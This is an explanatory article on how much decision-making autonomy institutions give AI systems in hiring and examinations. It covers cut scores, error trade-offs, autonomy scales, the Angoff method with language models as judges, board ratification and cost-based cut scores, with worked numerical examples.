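# How much autonomy to give AI in high-stakes selection: from setting cut scores to human approval of every decision

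## Cut scores, selection decisions and levels of autonomy

Employers, universities, examination boards and public agencies often choose among people by score. The score may come from a multiple-choice paper, an interview panel or an AI system that reads applications and estimates each applicant's suitability. A score affects no one until a person or machine compares it with a rule and acts on the result. The outcome is a *selection decision*, a decision to pass, advance, admit, hire or reject a particular person.

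Institutions usually select candidates using a *cut score* (also called a pass mark or threshold), the score at or above which a candidate passes or advances. Computers have applied cut scores for decades, but AI systems can now do more of the work before and after that step, from proposing the cut score to sending rejections. An institution therefore has to decide how much of its power over candidates to give a system. Both the *developer*, who builds the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it to select people, influence that decision.

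### What a cut score does

A cut score turns a scale with many values into two outcomes. On a test marked out of 100 with a cut of 60, a candidate with 59 gets the same result as a candidate with 12, and a different result from a candidate with 60. Yet most tests cannot distinguish between two people whose scores are very close, as Zieky and Perie point out in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide that the American testing organisation ETS produced for educators and policymakers. Chance therefore decides some cases near the cut. A candidate may pass because of a lucky guess, or because the marker gave a low 3 where a colleague would have given a high 2, and another may fail because of a bad morning.

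Any cut score produces two kinds of error: *false acceptances*, which pass people who are not qualified, and *false rejections*, which reject people who are. Both can occur even when nobody makes a mistake, because no test is perfectly reliable. Raising the cut score reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and lowering it does the reverse. A better test can reduce both kinds of error.

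Which error is worse depends on what the decision is for. Zieky and Perie give airline pilots as a clear case, since passing an incompetent candidate does more harm than failing a competent one. They find no such agreement about school tests. Some people think that failing marginal students punishes them for the faults of the schools, while others think that passing them harms the students and everyone else. Zieky and Perie treat this as a dispute about values that data cannot settle. They also deny that there is a "true" cut score that a perfect panel could discover. For the person concerned, what matters is *severity*, meaning how bad a wrong decision is for them and how hard it is to undo. Someone who wrongly fails a practice quiz loses an evening, whereas wrongly losing a licence to practise may end a career.

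### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, and 2,000 of the applicants are qualified. An AI system gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the applicant is qualified. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the system gives only four different scores.

| Group | Applicants | Score | Qualified | Not qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
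| A | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| C | 2,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| D | 6,000 | about 0.033 | 200 | 5,800 |
| All | 10,000 | | 2,000 | 8,000 |

These scores are *calibrated*, meaning that each score matches the proportion of people with that score who are qualified. One in five people who score 0.2 is qualified, as are nine in ten who score 0.9. An individual applicant either is qualified or isn't, and the 0.2 describes the group of applicants with that score.

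Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. A system that gave all 10,000 applicants a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated, because 2,000 of them are qualified, but useless, because no cut score could separate them. A calibrated average can also hide differences within a group. Group B might contain 500 people from one region, 300 of them qualified, and 500 from another, 200 of them qualified, and all 1,000 would still score 0.5. Calibration also holds only for a particular pool of people. If the employer advertises somewhere else next year, a score of 0.5 may mean a one in three chance of being qualified.

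With a cut score of 0.9, only Group A passes. The employer makes 100 false acceptances, and it makes 1,100 false rejections by turning away the qualified people in Groups B, C and D. With a cut of 0.5, Groups A and B pass, and the employer makes 600 errors of each kind. With a cut of 0.2, 4,000 people pass, false rejections fall to 200 and false acceptances rise to 2,200. The first two cuts both produce 1,200 errors, so to choose between them somebody has to judge how bad each kind of error is.

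The four groups are score bands, not demographic groups defined by sex, race or age. A selection procedure has *adverse impact* when one demographic group has a markedly lower pass rate than another. For example, there would be adverse impact if 10% of the women and 30% of the men reached the 0.5 cut, whatever the cause.

### Setting the cut and applying it

*Setting* a cut score means choosing it for everyone, while *applying* it means using it to decide one candidate's case. Setting affects far more people. An employer who lowers the cut score from 0.5 to 0.2 changes the outcome for all 2,000 people in Group C, whereas a recruiter who misapplies it changes the outcome for one person.

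Educational testing bodies divide the job of setting a cut score between two groups. In the procedure that Zieky and Perie describe, a panel of perhaps 10 to 15 judges who know the subject and the students recommends a provisional cut score. Authorized policymakers then adopt the operational cut score, which is used to classify students. They may change the panel's number for policy reasons, such as a preference for passing marginal students over failing them. This arrangement doesn't require a human proposer, so it is a natural model for letting an AI system propose a cut score and a board ratify it.

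An institution can automate either setting a standard or applying it, without automating both. Machine-marked examinations automate only the second, as does the American nursing licence examination, where a computer passes or fails each candidate against a standard that people chose. Automating only the setting of the standard is rarer. A university could, for example, have a program calculate, from the records of past students, the score at which an applicant has even odds of finishing the degree, while its tutors read every file and decide every case using that score as a guide.

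A fixed cut score gives humans only limited control over the setting, because changes to the model can change who passes. If the developer updates the model and half of Group C moves from 0.2 to 0.5, a thousand more people pass even though nobody has changed the cut. Quotas have a similar effect. An employer who asks for the best 500 applicants chooses how many people pass, and the 500th applicant's score determines the cut.

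### Scales of autonomy

An *autonomy level* is how much a system may decide without a person acting first. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It distinguishes ten levels at which a computer might share the work. The middle column below paraphrases the later version of the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), and the right-hand column applies each level to hiring.

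| Level | What the computer does | In hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A recruiter reads every application unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The system lists all the applicants |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The system draws up a shortlist |
| 4 | Suggests one | The system recommends a rejection |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The rejection goes out once the recruiter confirms it |
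| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The rejection goes out on Friday unless the recruiter stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The recruiter receives a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The recruiter can look the rejection up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so determines | The system reports only the rejections that it flags |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The recruiter has no part in it |

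The step from level 5 to level 6 is the important one for selection. Level 5 requires *approval*, meaning that a person must consent before a decision takes effect, while at level 6 the decision takes effect unless someone objects. If the recruiter is ill for a week, rejections wait at level 5 but all go out at level 6. Both levels allow an *override*, a person's decision that differs from the system's recommendation, but at level 6 the person must make it before a deadline.

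Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some concern, that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. One problem with the scale is its single dimension. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. An employer might let a system collect, transcribe and score interviews, leave the choice to a recruiter, and let the system send the letters. Separate levels show differences that a single level hides. Two employers may both be at level 5 for the choice, but the recruiter at one hears the interview while the recruiter at the other sees a machine's summary of it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, as when a recruiter who once read applications now checks scores.

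More recently, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, described autonomy by the role that remains for the user. Their subject is AI agents, software systems built around AI models that take actions in an environment such as a web browser. The five roles run from least to most autonomy:

- An operator plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
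- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over any part of them.
- A consultant gives feedback and direction to an agent that leads, and may have no means of taking over directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot resolve or an action that needs a signature.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

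The labels are slightly misleading when applied to selection. Feng's approver signs off consequential actions and any others the user specified beforehand, which can be far looser than requiring a person to approve every decision. An official who can reverse one applicant's result without stopping the process has more power than Feng's observer, who can only stop the whole process. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes expert work and consider the approver role ideal for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. Hiring and examining fit neither description well, because they involve many decisions, often with high stakes.

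These scales also leave out the applicant. The human in Sheridan and Verplank's scale is the person at the controls, and the user in Feng's is whoever (or whatever) asks the agent for its services. Neither scale has a separate level or role for appeals, in which applicants ask a person to look at a decision that has already taken effect, though appeals are one of the main protections an institution can offer. Neither has a separate place for the choice of cut score.

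### Permission and capability

Writers on AI use the word autonomy in two senses. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) define it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng and colleagues define it by how far a developer designs an agent to work without its user, which they regard as a decision. If a deployer puts a recruiter between a scoring system and the applicants, the system keeps all its autonomy under the first definition but loses much of it under the second. Under the second definition, a program that can only do sums but runs all day in the background without supervision has more autonomy than a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action.

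For selection, the sense of autonomy that matters is permission. The distinction is easy to lose, and Feng and colleagues lose it in their own proposal for measuring autonomy. They would run an agent on a task with no human help, give it the highest level if it reaches a set standard of success, and otherwise add help step by step until it does. This measures how little help the agent needs, not how much a deployer has allowed it to do.

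Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first rate what a system can do on a five-level scale, and the rating sets the most autonomy the company may permit. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, considering the impact of the system's actions, whether anyone can reverse them and who answers for them. The level they finally permit may be well below the maximum. The paper compares this to an employee who is able to sign a contract but still has to ask first. The five levels of permission are serving as a tool that a person calls up for each task, giving advice, acting under supervision, working towards goals that people set, and operating under a policy with no routine intervention. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the company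 should redesign the application rather than deploy it as it stands. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the lowest three levels.

The separation between capability and permission also applies to selection, but the limit that capability places on permission fits less well. In Zheng and colleagues' table, a system with the lowest capability may have only the lowest level of permission. Yet comparing a score with 0.5 takes almost no capability, and institutions have long let machines make final decisions this way. A one-line rule in a recruitment database, whose authority comes entirely from the deployer, can reject more people in a night than a panel sees in a year.

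### A grid of who sets and who decides

Because setting and applying are separate powers, one ladder cannot describe a selection system. Two scales at right angles can.

The first scale is how much autonomy an AI system has over the cut score. At the lowest level, people set the score. At the second, the system proposes a score that takes effect only when people approve it. At the third, the system can move the score within limits that people have fixed, say between 0.4 and 0.6. At the highest level, the system sets the score alone.

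The second scale concerns individual cases and has five positions. At the first, a person decides, with or without seeing a score. At the second, the system recommends and a person approves. At the third, the system decides only clear cases and passes the rest to a person; the scores at which it passes cases on form the *review band*. At the fourth, the system decides with immediate effect, but the applicant may appeal to a person. At the fifth, the system decides alone. In the running example, people handle all 10,000 cases at the first two positions, and 3,000 at the third if the review band covers Groups B and C. At the last two, they handle none before the result takes effect.

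The cells below give an illustration of each combination.

| Who sets the cut | A person decides | AI recommends, a person approves | AI decides clear cases only | AI decides, subject to appeal | AI alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Tutors read each file against a fixed standard | A recruiter confirms each pass and each rejection | The system passes A and rejects D; staff read B and C | A machine marks the examination; candidates can ask for a re-mark | A machine marks a screening quiz; the result is final |
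| **AI proposes, people ratify** | A board adopts a calculated cut; interviewers decide | A board adopts the cut; an officer signs each result | A board adopts both edges of the review band | A board adopts the cut; rejected applicants can appeal | A board votes once and nobody looks at a case |
| **AI within limits** | The cut moves between 0.4 and 0.6; recruiters use it as a guide | The cut moves in that range; a recruiter signs each result | The system widens the band when staff have time | The system finds the cut that fills 500 places; appeals are open | The system fills 500 places with no appeal |
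| **AI alone** | The system resets the guide line daily; a person reads every file | The system moves the line; a person signs each result | The system chooses which cases people see | The system tunes its own cut; applicants can appeal | The system tunes its own cut and rejects without recourse |

These twenty cells do not form a single scale of AI autonomy. In the machine-marked quiz with a final result, the AI decides each case but has no say over the standard. With the daily guide line, the AI sets the standard and a person decides each case. Which arrangement gives the AI more power depends on whether that person is really free to depart from the line. If the employer expects its recruiters to follow it, the AI is in effect deciding the cases as well, even though the arrangement sits in the column headed "A person decides".

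The grid's usefulness depends on deployers placing their systems on it honestly. The test is *meaningful human involvement*, which means review by a person who has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result, and who considers the case. Three arrangements show how far a system's official cell can differ from its real one.

**A ranked list.** The system sorts the 10,000 applicants by score and rejects nobody. A recruiter reads the first page, which holds 50 names, and hires from it. A person decides only those 50 cases, although the process formally leaves every decision to a person. The other 9,950 applicants, about 1,955 of them qualified, lose their chance because of where the system put them. The cut score is the bottom of the page, and whoever designed the screen set it, probably without knowing. All 1,000 people in Group A have the same score of 0.9, so the 50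 on the first page got there by some tie-breaking rule, such as the order in which their applications arrived. The list belongs in two cells because a person decides for the first page and the AI alone decides for everybody below it.

*Meaningful human involvement*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection authority, includes a case study of a manager who sees each candidate marked red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but looks first at the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. Such cases may be common, since the ICO's March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions. The report is based on voluntary conversations with over 30 employers, not an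 audit, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, though the employers who volunteered are unlikely to be the most careless.

An application form uses a knock-out question when it asks "Do you hold a driving licence?" and rejects everyone who ticks no. Few people would call this AI, but it belongs on the grid where people set the cut and the machine alone decides, because the grid shows what a machine is permitted to do, however simple the machine is. The question is a one-item test with a cut score of one, and no strength elsewhere can make up for failing it. Zieky and Perie call this conjunctive scoring, in which a candidate must pass each part separately. In compensatory scoring, a high mark on one part can offset a low mark on another. In their example, the cuts are 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra, so a student who scores 20 and 36 fails under the conjunctive rule but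 passes under the compensatory one.

They see good reasons for conjunctive rules in some cases. Excellent reading, for example, should not make up for an inability to speak the language. But they warn that under such a rule the least reliable part controls the result, and shorter tests tend to be less reliable than longer ones. A single tick-box is as short as a test can be. If one qualified applicant in a hundred misreads the question, 20 of the 2,000 are out before anybody has scored anything. What the question measures also matters. A driver either has a licence or doesn't. "Do you have five years' experience?" looks the same on the form, but it sets a cut score on a continuous quantity and rejects the applicant with four years and eleven months.

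**Bulk approval.** Suppose the system recommends 400 rejections, and the recruiter selects them all and approves them with one click. The deployer records 400 approvals. Each selection decision concerns a particular person, so the recruiter made 400 decisions, and if approving them took 20 seconds, each one got a twentieth of a second. If all 400 people came from Group D, the recruiter rejected about 13 who were qualified; if they came from Group C, about 80. Feng and colleagues make the general point that an agent that needs only a simple approval to act carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

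The recruiter may still have done something useful. Suppose she had read 40 of the 400 files beforehand, found the recommendations sound and concluded that the cut score was in the right place. Her click was then a considered approval of the cut score for all 400 people, which counts as setting it. The system alone decided the 360 cases she had not read.

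## Setting a cut score by judgement, with experts or language models as judges

Anyone who chooses a cut score has to decide how good a candidate must be to pass. Records can show how many people would pass at 60 or 65, and sometimes how those people later did at work, but people still have to judge how good, say, a new nurse has to be. Examination boards have therefore long asked panels of experts to make that judgement. Researchers have now put the same questions to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

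### A standard and a number

In *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), Cizek uses a distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. A *performance standard* is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a *passing score* is the point on a particular test that represents it. For example, the standard might be that a candidate can work out a safe dose without help. The passing score for that standard might be 70 marks on this year's paper, but 64 on next year's if that paper is harder.

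Early specialists often assumed that a correct cut score existed and that their task was to estimate it. In 1978 Gene Glass argued that every attempt to set a standard was either blatantly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. His opponents replied that a judgement is not necessarily capricious just because a person has to make it. Many specialists then gave up the idea of a true cut score. Cizek instead defines standard setting as properly following a rational system of rules to produce a number, and compares it to due process in law.

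An AI system that sets cut scores is hard to test because, unlike with a system that marks arithmetic, there are no correct answers to check it against. Comparing its cut scores with a human panel's shows only whether the two judgements agree.

### The modified Angoff method

The most widely used procedure is the Angoff method, which William Angoff outlined in 1971. The judges first agree on a description of the *minimally competent candidate*, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates, for each question, how many out of 100 such candidates would answer correctly. A judge's cut score is the average of their estimates, and the panel's cut score is the average across judges.

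Suppose three judges rate a five-question test on drug doses for trainee nurses.

| Question | Amira | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a label | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Convert units | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Dose by body weight | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Spot an allergy | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Infusion rate | 40 | 30 | 65 | 45 |
| **Judge's cut score** | **68** | **58** | **75** | **67** |

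The panel's cut is 67%, or 3.35 questions out of five, so a trainee needs four correct answers. Ben's cut alone would be 2.9 questions, so three correct answers would be enough.

The word "modified" usually refers to a second round, in which the judges see one another's ratings and may change their own. Here Chloe might learn that the course barely covers infusion rates and lower her rating of 65. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues note in *Insights into the Angoff method* (2016) that a second round increases agreement between judges. In an example from Cizek, with 13 judges and ten questions, the judges' individual cuts ranged from 57 to 82 in the first round and from 63 to 79 in the second, while the average moved only from 72.6 to 73.8. We can't tell from these numbers whether the judges had learned something or were just conforming.

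An Angoff rating combines a value judgement with a prediction. Deciding who counts as minimally competent is the value judgement. If the panel decides that a new nurse must be able to work unsupervised, every rating in the table should rise. Estimating how many minimally competent nurses would get the infusion question right is a prediction, which evidence can inform.

Experts are not especially good at predicting how borderline candidates will do on each question. Tavakol (2023), in *Intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, describes judges who expect too much of these candidates on hard questions and too little on easy ones. According to *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (2020), estimates from fewer than ten test-takers can track the true difficulty of questions better than expert judgement does. A 1993 report for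 the American National Academy of Education, which Cizek discusses, called the method "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that judges may be unable to form a stable picture of a borderline candidate.

### Ten teachers and five language models

In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), teachers and language models rated the same examination, a second-year final at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. It had 120 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biochemistry and genetics, and 73 students sat it.

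The ten teachers attended two one-hour training sessions and practised on five other questions. They received the correct answers and the students' previous grade averages, then rated all 120 questions without discussing them. The five models received the training slides, the questions with answers, the grade averages and an instruction to act as a faculty expert, and each did the task once.

| | Ten teachers | Five models |
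|---|---|---|
| Average cut score (%) | 69.13 | 68.94 |
| Lowest and highest individual cut | 59.23 and 81.21 | 66.18 and 72.15 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.738 | 0.823 |
| Estimated error of the average (points) | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| Cut after deduction (%) | 64.67 | 64.48 |
| Students passing | 52 of 73 (71.2%) | 52 of 73 (71.2%) |

The *generalizability coefficient* here measures how dependably a panel sorts the questions from easy to hard, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the variance between questions, divided by that same variance plus the panel's disagreement over particular questions:

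G = question variance ÷ (question variance + disagreement variance ÷ number of judges)

This gives 58.94 ÷ (58.94 + 209.50 ÷ 10), or 0.738, for the teachers and 126.36 ÷ (126.36 + 136.24 ÷ 5), or 0.823, for the models. On these figures, the school would need about 17 teachers to match the five models' coefficient. The coefficient leaves out how harsh or lenient each judge is overall, but the estimated error includes it. The teachers differed far more in harshness, with a variance of 52.64 against 7.12 for the models.

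Before deciding who had passed, the researchers lowered the cut score by one *standard error of measurement*, the typical gap between a student's score and their average over many equivalent papers. It equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of one minus the test's reliability, which here is 15.0 × √(1 − 0.91), or about 4.5 points. Lowering the cut score reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances, so an examiner of airline pilots might raise it by 4.5 points instead.

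The equal pass rates follow from the averages, so they are not further evidence for the models. A student can't get a fraction of a question right, so both cuts after deduction come to 78 correct answers out of 120, and the same 52 students pass under either. Kassab and colleagues also tried a method that derives the cut from the score of a student near the top of the class. Five more students failed under that method, whereas replacing the teachers with models changed no one's result.

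The paper is inconsistent about which models it tested. It lists GPT-5.2 in the abstract and results but GPT-5.4 in the methods section. It also refers to another model as MedGemma in most places but as Med-PaLM 2, a different Google system, in the table of scores. A school that wanted to repeat the procedure wouldn't know exactly which models to use.

### From agreeing with a panel to replacing it

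The strongest results in favour of letting the five models set next year's cut score measure their consistency, which can't show that the cut score is in the right place. If every model had rated every question ten points higher, their cut score would have been about 79%, but the generalizability coefficient and the estimated error would have been the same, because both depend only on differences between ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes a similar point about essay marking. Two markers can agree equally well with a reference about which essays are better even if one is much harsher, and the harsher marker will fail more essays at the same pass mark.

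The teachers' average is the main check against such a shift, but not a very firm one. Without the three harshest teachers, it would have been 64.9 instead of 69.1. Combining the estimated errors of the two panels gives a standard error of about 2.7 points for the difference between their results. The match to within 0.2 points was therefore partly luck, and a gap of three or four points would not have been surprising with a different ten teachers and five models.

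Both panels had also seen the students' grades. Kassab and colleagues acknowledge that this may have brought the two averages closer together, and that the models may agree with each other because their training data and design are similar. Averaging ratings tends to cancel independent errors but not shared ones, however many models take part. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, four recent models scored simulated counselling sessions, and all four gave higher scores than the expert panel on the same two measures. On one measure, the gaps ranged from 1.17 to 1.93 points, so averaging the models would still leave a gap of 1.5 points.

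A panel of models can also hide disagreement among experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with 26 models on essays from the Thai bar examination. On three contested answers, one examiner gave marks of 1 to 2 while the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 favoured the same side. Someone who saw only the models' average would have little reason to suspect that the examiners disagreed.

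Language models may be too capable to imagine a borderline candidate. Quesen (2026), of the American research organisation WestEd, calls this the "too good" problem and cites research in which weaker models simulated students better than stronger ones did, because the stronger ones couldn't give convincingly poor answers. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports a similar gap among simulated respondents. On a set of questions about personal computers, people used the lowest answer category in 21.5% of responses and the models in 0.18%. A judge who pictures borderline candidates as too capable will set the cut too high. However, the models in the medical school study didn't set a higher cut than the teachers, and estimating how many students will fail a question is a different task from imitating a student who fails it.

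Kassab and colleagues asked the models how they had defined a minimally competent candidate, and the answers differed. DeepSeek's answer was students with grades near the pass threshold, Grok's was someone who makes common and predictable errors, and MedGemma's covered only the difficulty of the questions. These explanations were produced afterwards and may not reflect how the models arrived at their numbers. The training material defined the candidate as a student who "struggles to achieve scores above the cut-off threshold", which was not much help either because it assumes the threshold that the panel was there to find.

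The best argument for using models as judges is that human panels are worse than people like to admit. They are expensive and small, and their results depend on who takes part. The teachers at the medical school made 1,200 estimates and still ended up 22 points apart. Some colleges don't have ten people who could serve on a panel. Models can also be very consistent in related work. *Are LLMs better expert judges?* tested 11 models and found that several agreed almost perfectly with their own earlier judgements when repeatedly asked whether test items were relevant. A college that could otherwise find only two lecturers may well get a better result from five models.

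That reply is a good case for using models, but panels don't have to vary as much as they did in the medical school study. Its teachers had no second round, which would probably have brought their judgements closer together. The models were each run only once, so nobody knows how much their cut scores would change on a second run. The direct evidence also comes from one examination at one school. Kassab and colleagues believe theirs is the first published comparison of language models and human judges in Angoff standard setting for medical education, and they say that their findings don't support independent use of models in high-stakes assessments. Trials on the narrower task of predicting question difficulty are only modestly encouraging. Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2025), in *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, suggest that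 banks of questions with known difficulty may offer a more stable basis for operational use.

The remaining objection concerns legitimacy, and better models would not remove it. A licence certifies to the public that its holder has met the standards of a profession, and members of the profession can defend those standards to a candidate who fails. Ten teachers can explain why they expected a borderline student to know a particular fact, and they answer for the result. Jaeger, another specialist whom Cizek cites, thought that a panel should ideally sample every population with a legitimate interest in the outcome. Language models have no such interest and represent nobody. This counts against letting them set the cut score alone, but much less against letting them propose one, since a board that adopts the proposal can give it authority and take responsibility for it.

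### What professional and legal rules ask

The main professional rules in the United States are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations for education, psychology and measurement publish jointly. They are guidance, not law, but according to the e-Assessment Association's *AI and the future of testing standards*, courts and accreditors measure credentialing programmes against them. Under the 1985 edition, as Cizek summarises it, a testing body should explain its method and its reasons for the cut score, state the participants' qualifications, and report the error of measurement at or near the cut. A body that uses a language model has no obvious way to state the model's qualifications, and evidence of how well it predicts difficulty would cover only part of a judge's job.

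The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) accredits American certification programmes. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Certification Programs* (2025) allows AI to analyse performance data and suggest changes to a passing standard, but subject experts must assess the suggestions critically. AI must not replace the professional judgement of the people who set the standard, and it can't stand in for an expert panel "or panel member". A programme that gave even one of ten panel seats to a language model would therefore go against this guidance. NCCA may base accreditation decisions on it.

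For employers in the United States, the main federal text is the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It says that cutoff scores should normally be reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency in the workforce. An employer that ranks applicants may use a higher cut if people below it would have little chance of a job anyway, but should consider the degree of adverse impact, for which the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. The proficiency standard applies whether a person or a machine proposed the score, and agreement among five models on a score of 69 doesn't show that the score meets it.

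These guidelines may not last much longer. On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sent the White House office that reviews regulations a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of its version, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC's version, which matters most to private employers, stays in force until the rule takes effect. Employers would still be liable for unjustified adverse impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the rule can't change, but they would lose what National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) calls the employer's safe harbour for validation. They would still have to defend their cut scores in court,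 with less official guidance on how to do so.

### Ratification, permitted ranges and fixing the cut in advance

The simplest way to limit a model's power over the cut score is to require a board to ratify the score, as policymakers already do with the recommendations of expert panels. Ratification takes little time for the number of people it protects. If ten board members each spend an hour on the cut score for 10,000 applicants, they spend 3.6 seconds per applicant in total, far less than it would take to read the files.

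Ratification can still become a formality if the board receives only the number 69, since it can then do little except agree. To judge that cut score, the members need the description of the borderline candidate, the ratings for each question, the spread between judges or repeated runs, and the pass rates at several possible cuts. It would also help if they wrote down the range they consider acceptable before seeing the model's figure, so that it doesn't influence them.

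A board can turn such a range into a formal limit with Hofstee's compromise method, which dates from 1983. Each judge answers four questions, and the panel averages the answers. Suppose the averages are these:

- The lowest acceptable cut, even if every candidate reached it, is 60.
- The highest acceptable cut, even if no candidate reached it, is 70.
- The lowest acceptable failure rate is 10%.
- The highest tolerable failure rate is 30%.

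The panel draws a straight line on a graph of cut scores against failure rates, from a cut of 70 with 10% failing to a cut of 60 with 30% failing. It then plots the share of candidates who would actually fail at each possible cut, and the passing score is where this curve crosses the line. For example, the curve crosses the line at 65 if a cut of 60 would fail 10% of candidates, 65 would fail 20%, 68 would fail 28% and 70 would fail 36%.

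The same four numbers can limit an AI system. In this example the system could adopt a cut of 68 without asking anyone, but not 70, which is within the permitted scores but would fail too many people. If the exam was so hard that even a cut of 60 would fail 45% of the candidates, the line and the curve never meet, so no cut is acceptable and the system has to hand the decision back to the board.

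Limits on the failure rate suit professional credentials less well than some other uses. The 2014 edition of the *Standards* says that a body awarding a professional credential should base the passing level on the knowledge and skills the work requires, and should not adjust it to control how many people pass. A licensing board can treat a surprising failure rate as a reason to re-examine the exam and the ratings, but should not lower the cut just to let more people pass.

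Whoever sets the cut should, if possible, do so before seeing the results, because someone who knows the scores can pick a cut that passes a favoured candidate or fails an unwelcome one. The Angoff method allows the cut to be set in advance because the judges rate the questions and don't need anyone's answers. A cut calculated from outcome data can't be set until the outcomes are known. Hofstee's method needs the candidates' scores, but a board can still fix the four limits and the rule for combining them beforehand.

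Committing to a method in advance matters more when the judges are language models, because rerunning them costs almost nothing. A department that wanted fewer failures could keep rewording its description of the borderline candidate until the models' average fell from 69 to 66, then send the board only the last run. This would be hard to do with ten teachers. The board should fix the model version, the prompt, the number of runs and the way of averaging them before the first run, and keep the results of every run. It should also decide beforehand whether to deduct anything for measurement error. At the medical school, that deduction lowered the pass mark from 83 correct answers to 78. Replacing the teachers with models would not have changed the pass mark.

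## Computing a cut score from data

An organisation that knows how earlier candidates turned out can have a system calculate the cut score from its records, instead of asking a panel to imagine a borderline candidate. Somebody must first tell the system what to aim for. Three aims are common: minimising the harm from errors, filling a fixed number of places, and limiting the share of unqualified people among those who pass. These aims produce different cut scores for the same 10,000 applicants.

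### From the costs of errors

Suppose that an applicant's score, p, is the probability that they are qualified, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Advancing the applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false acceptance. The expected cost of rejecting them is p × the cost of a false rejection. Advancing is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false acceptance ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

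If a false acceptance has a weight of 1 and a false rejection has a weight of 3, the cut is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. Groups A and B advance, which produces 600 false acceptances and 600 false rejections, for a weighted total of 600 × 1 + 600 × 3 = 2,400. The total would be 3,400 if only Group A advanced and 2,800 if Groups A, B and C advanced.

The employer needs to estimate only how many times worse a false rejection is than a false acceptance, and a rough estimate is often enough. Group B advances whenever a false rejection is worse, Group C when it is more than four times as bad, and Group D when it is more than 29 times as bad. An employer who is unsure whether it is twice or three times as bad doesn't need to decide, because Groups A and B advance either way.

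The choice of whose losses to count matters more. An employer that counts only its own might weight a false acceptance at 3, because it pays months of salary to someone who can't do the job, and a false rejection at 1, because another good applicant will probably turn up. The cut score is then 0.75, which rejects 1,100 qualified people. The applicant's loss from being rejected affects the cut score only if someone decides to include it.

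The rule also depends on calibration. Suppose that next year one in three of the people who score 0.2 is qualified. Rejecting the 2,000 people in Group C would then cost 2,000, and advancing them would cost about 1,333, but the system would still reject them because 0.2 is below 0.25. The rule also allows only two choices, rejecting or advancing. The next section covers the review band, which comes from adding a third choice, having a person look at the case at a cost.

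### From the number of places

An employer with 1,000 interview places can advance the 1,000 highest scorers. In the example, these are the people in Group A, so the employer again turns away 1,100 of the 2,000 qualified applicants.

This method is probably so common because nobody has to estimate a cost or define a minimum standard. But the cut score depends on who else applies. If another 1,000 people as strong as Group A apply next year, half of those who score 0.9 will be rejected. If Group A shrinks to 200, the other 800 places will go to people from Group B, about 400 of them unqualified. Passing shows that a candidate outscored others, which is a reasonable basis for an interview shortlist but not for licensing a nurse.

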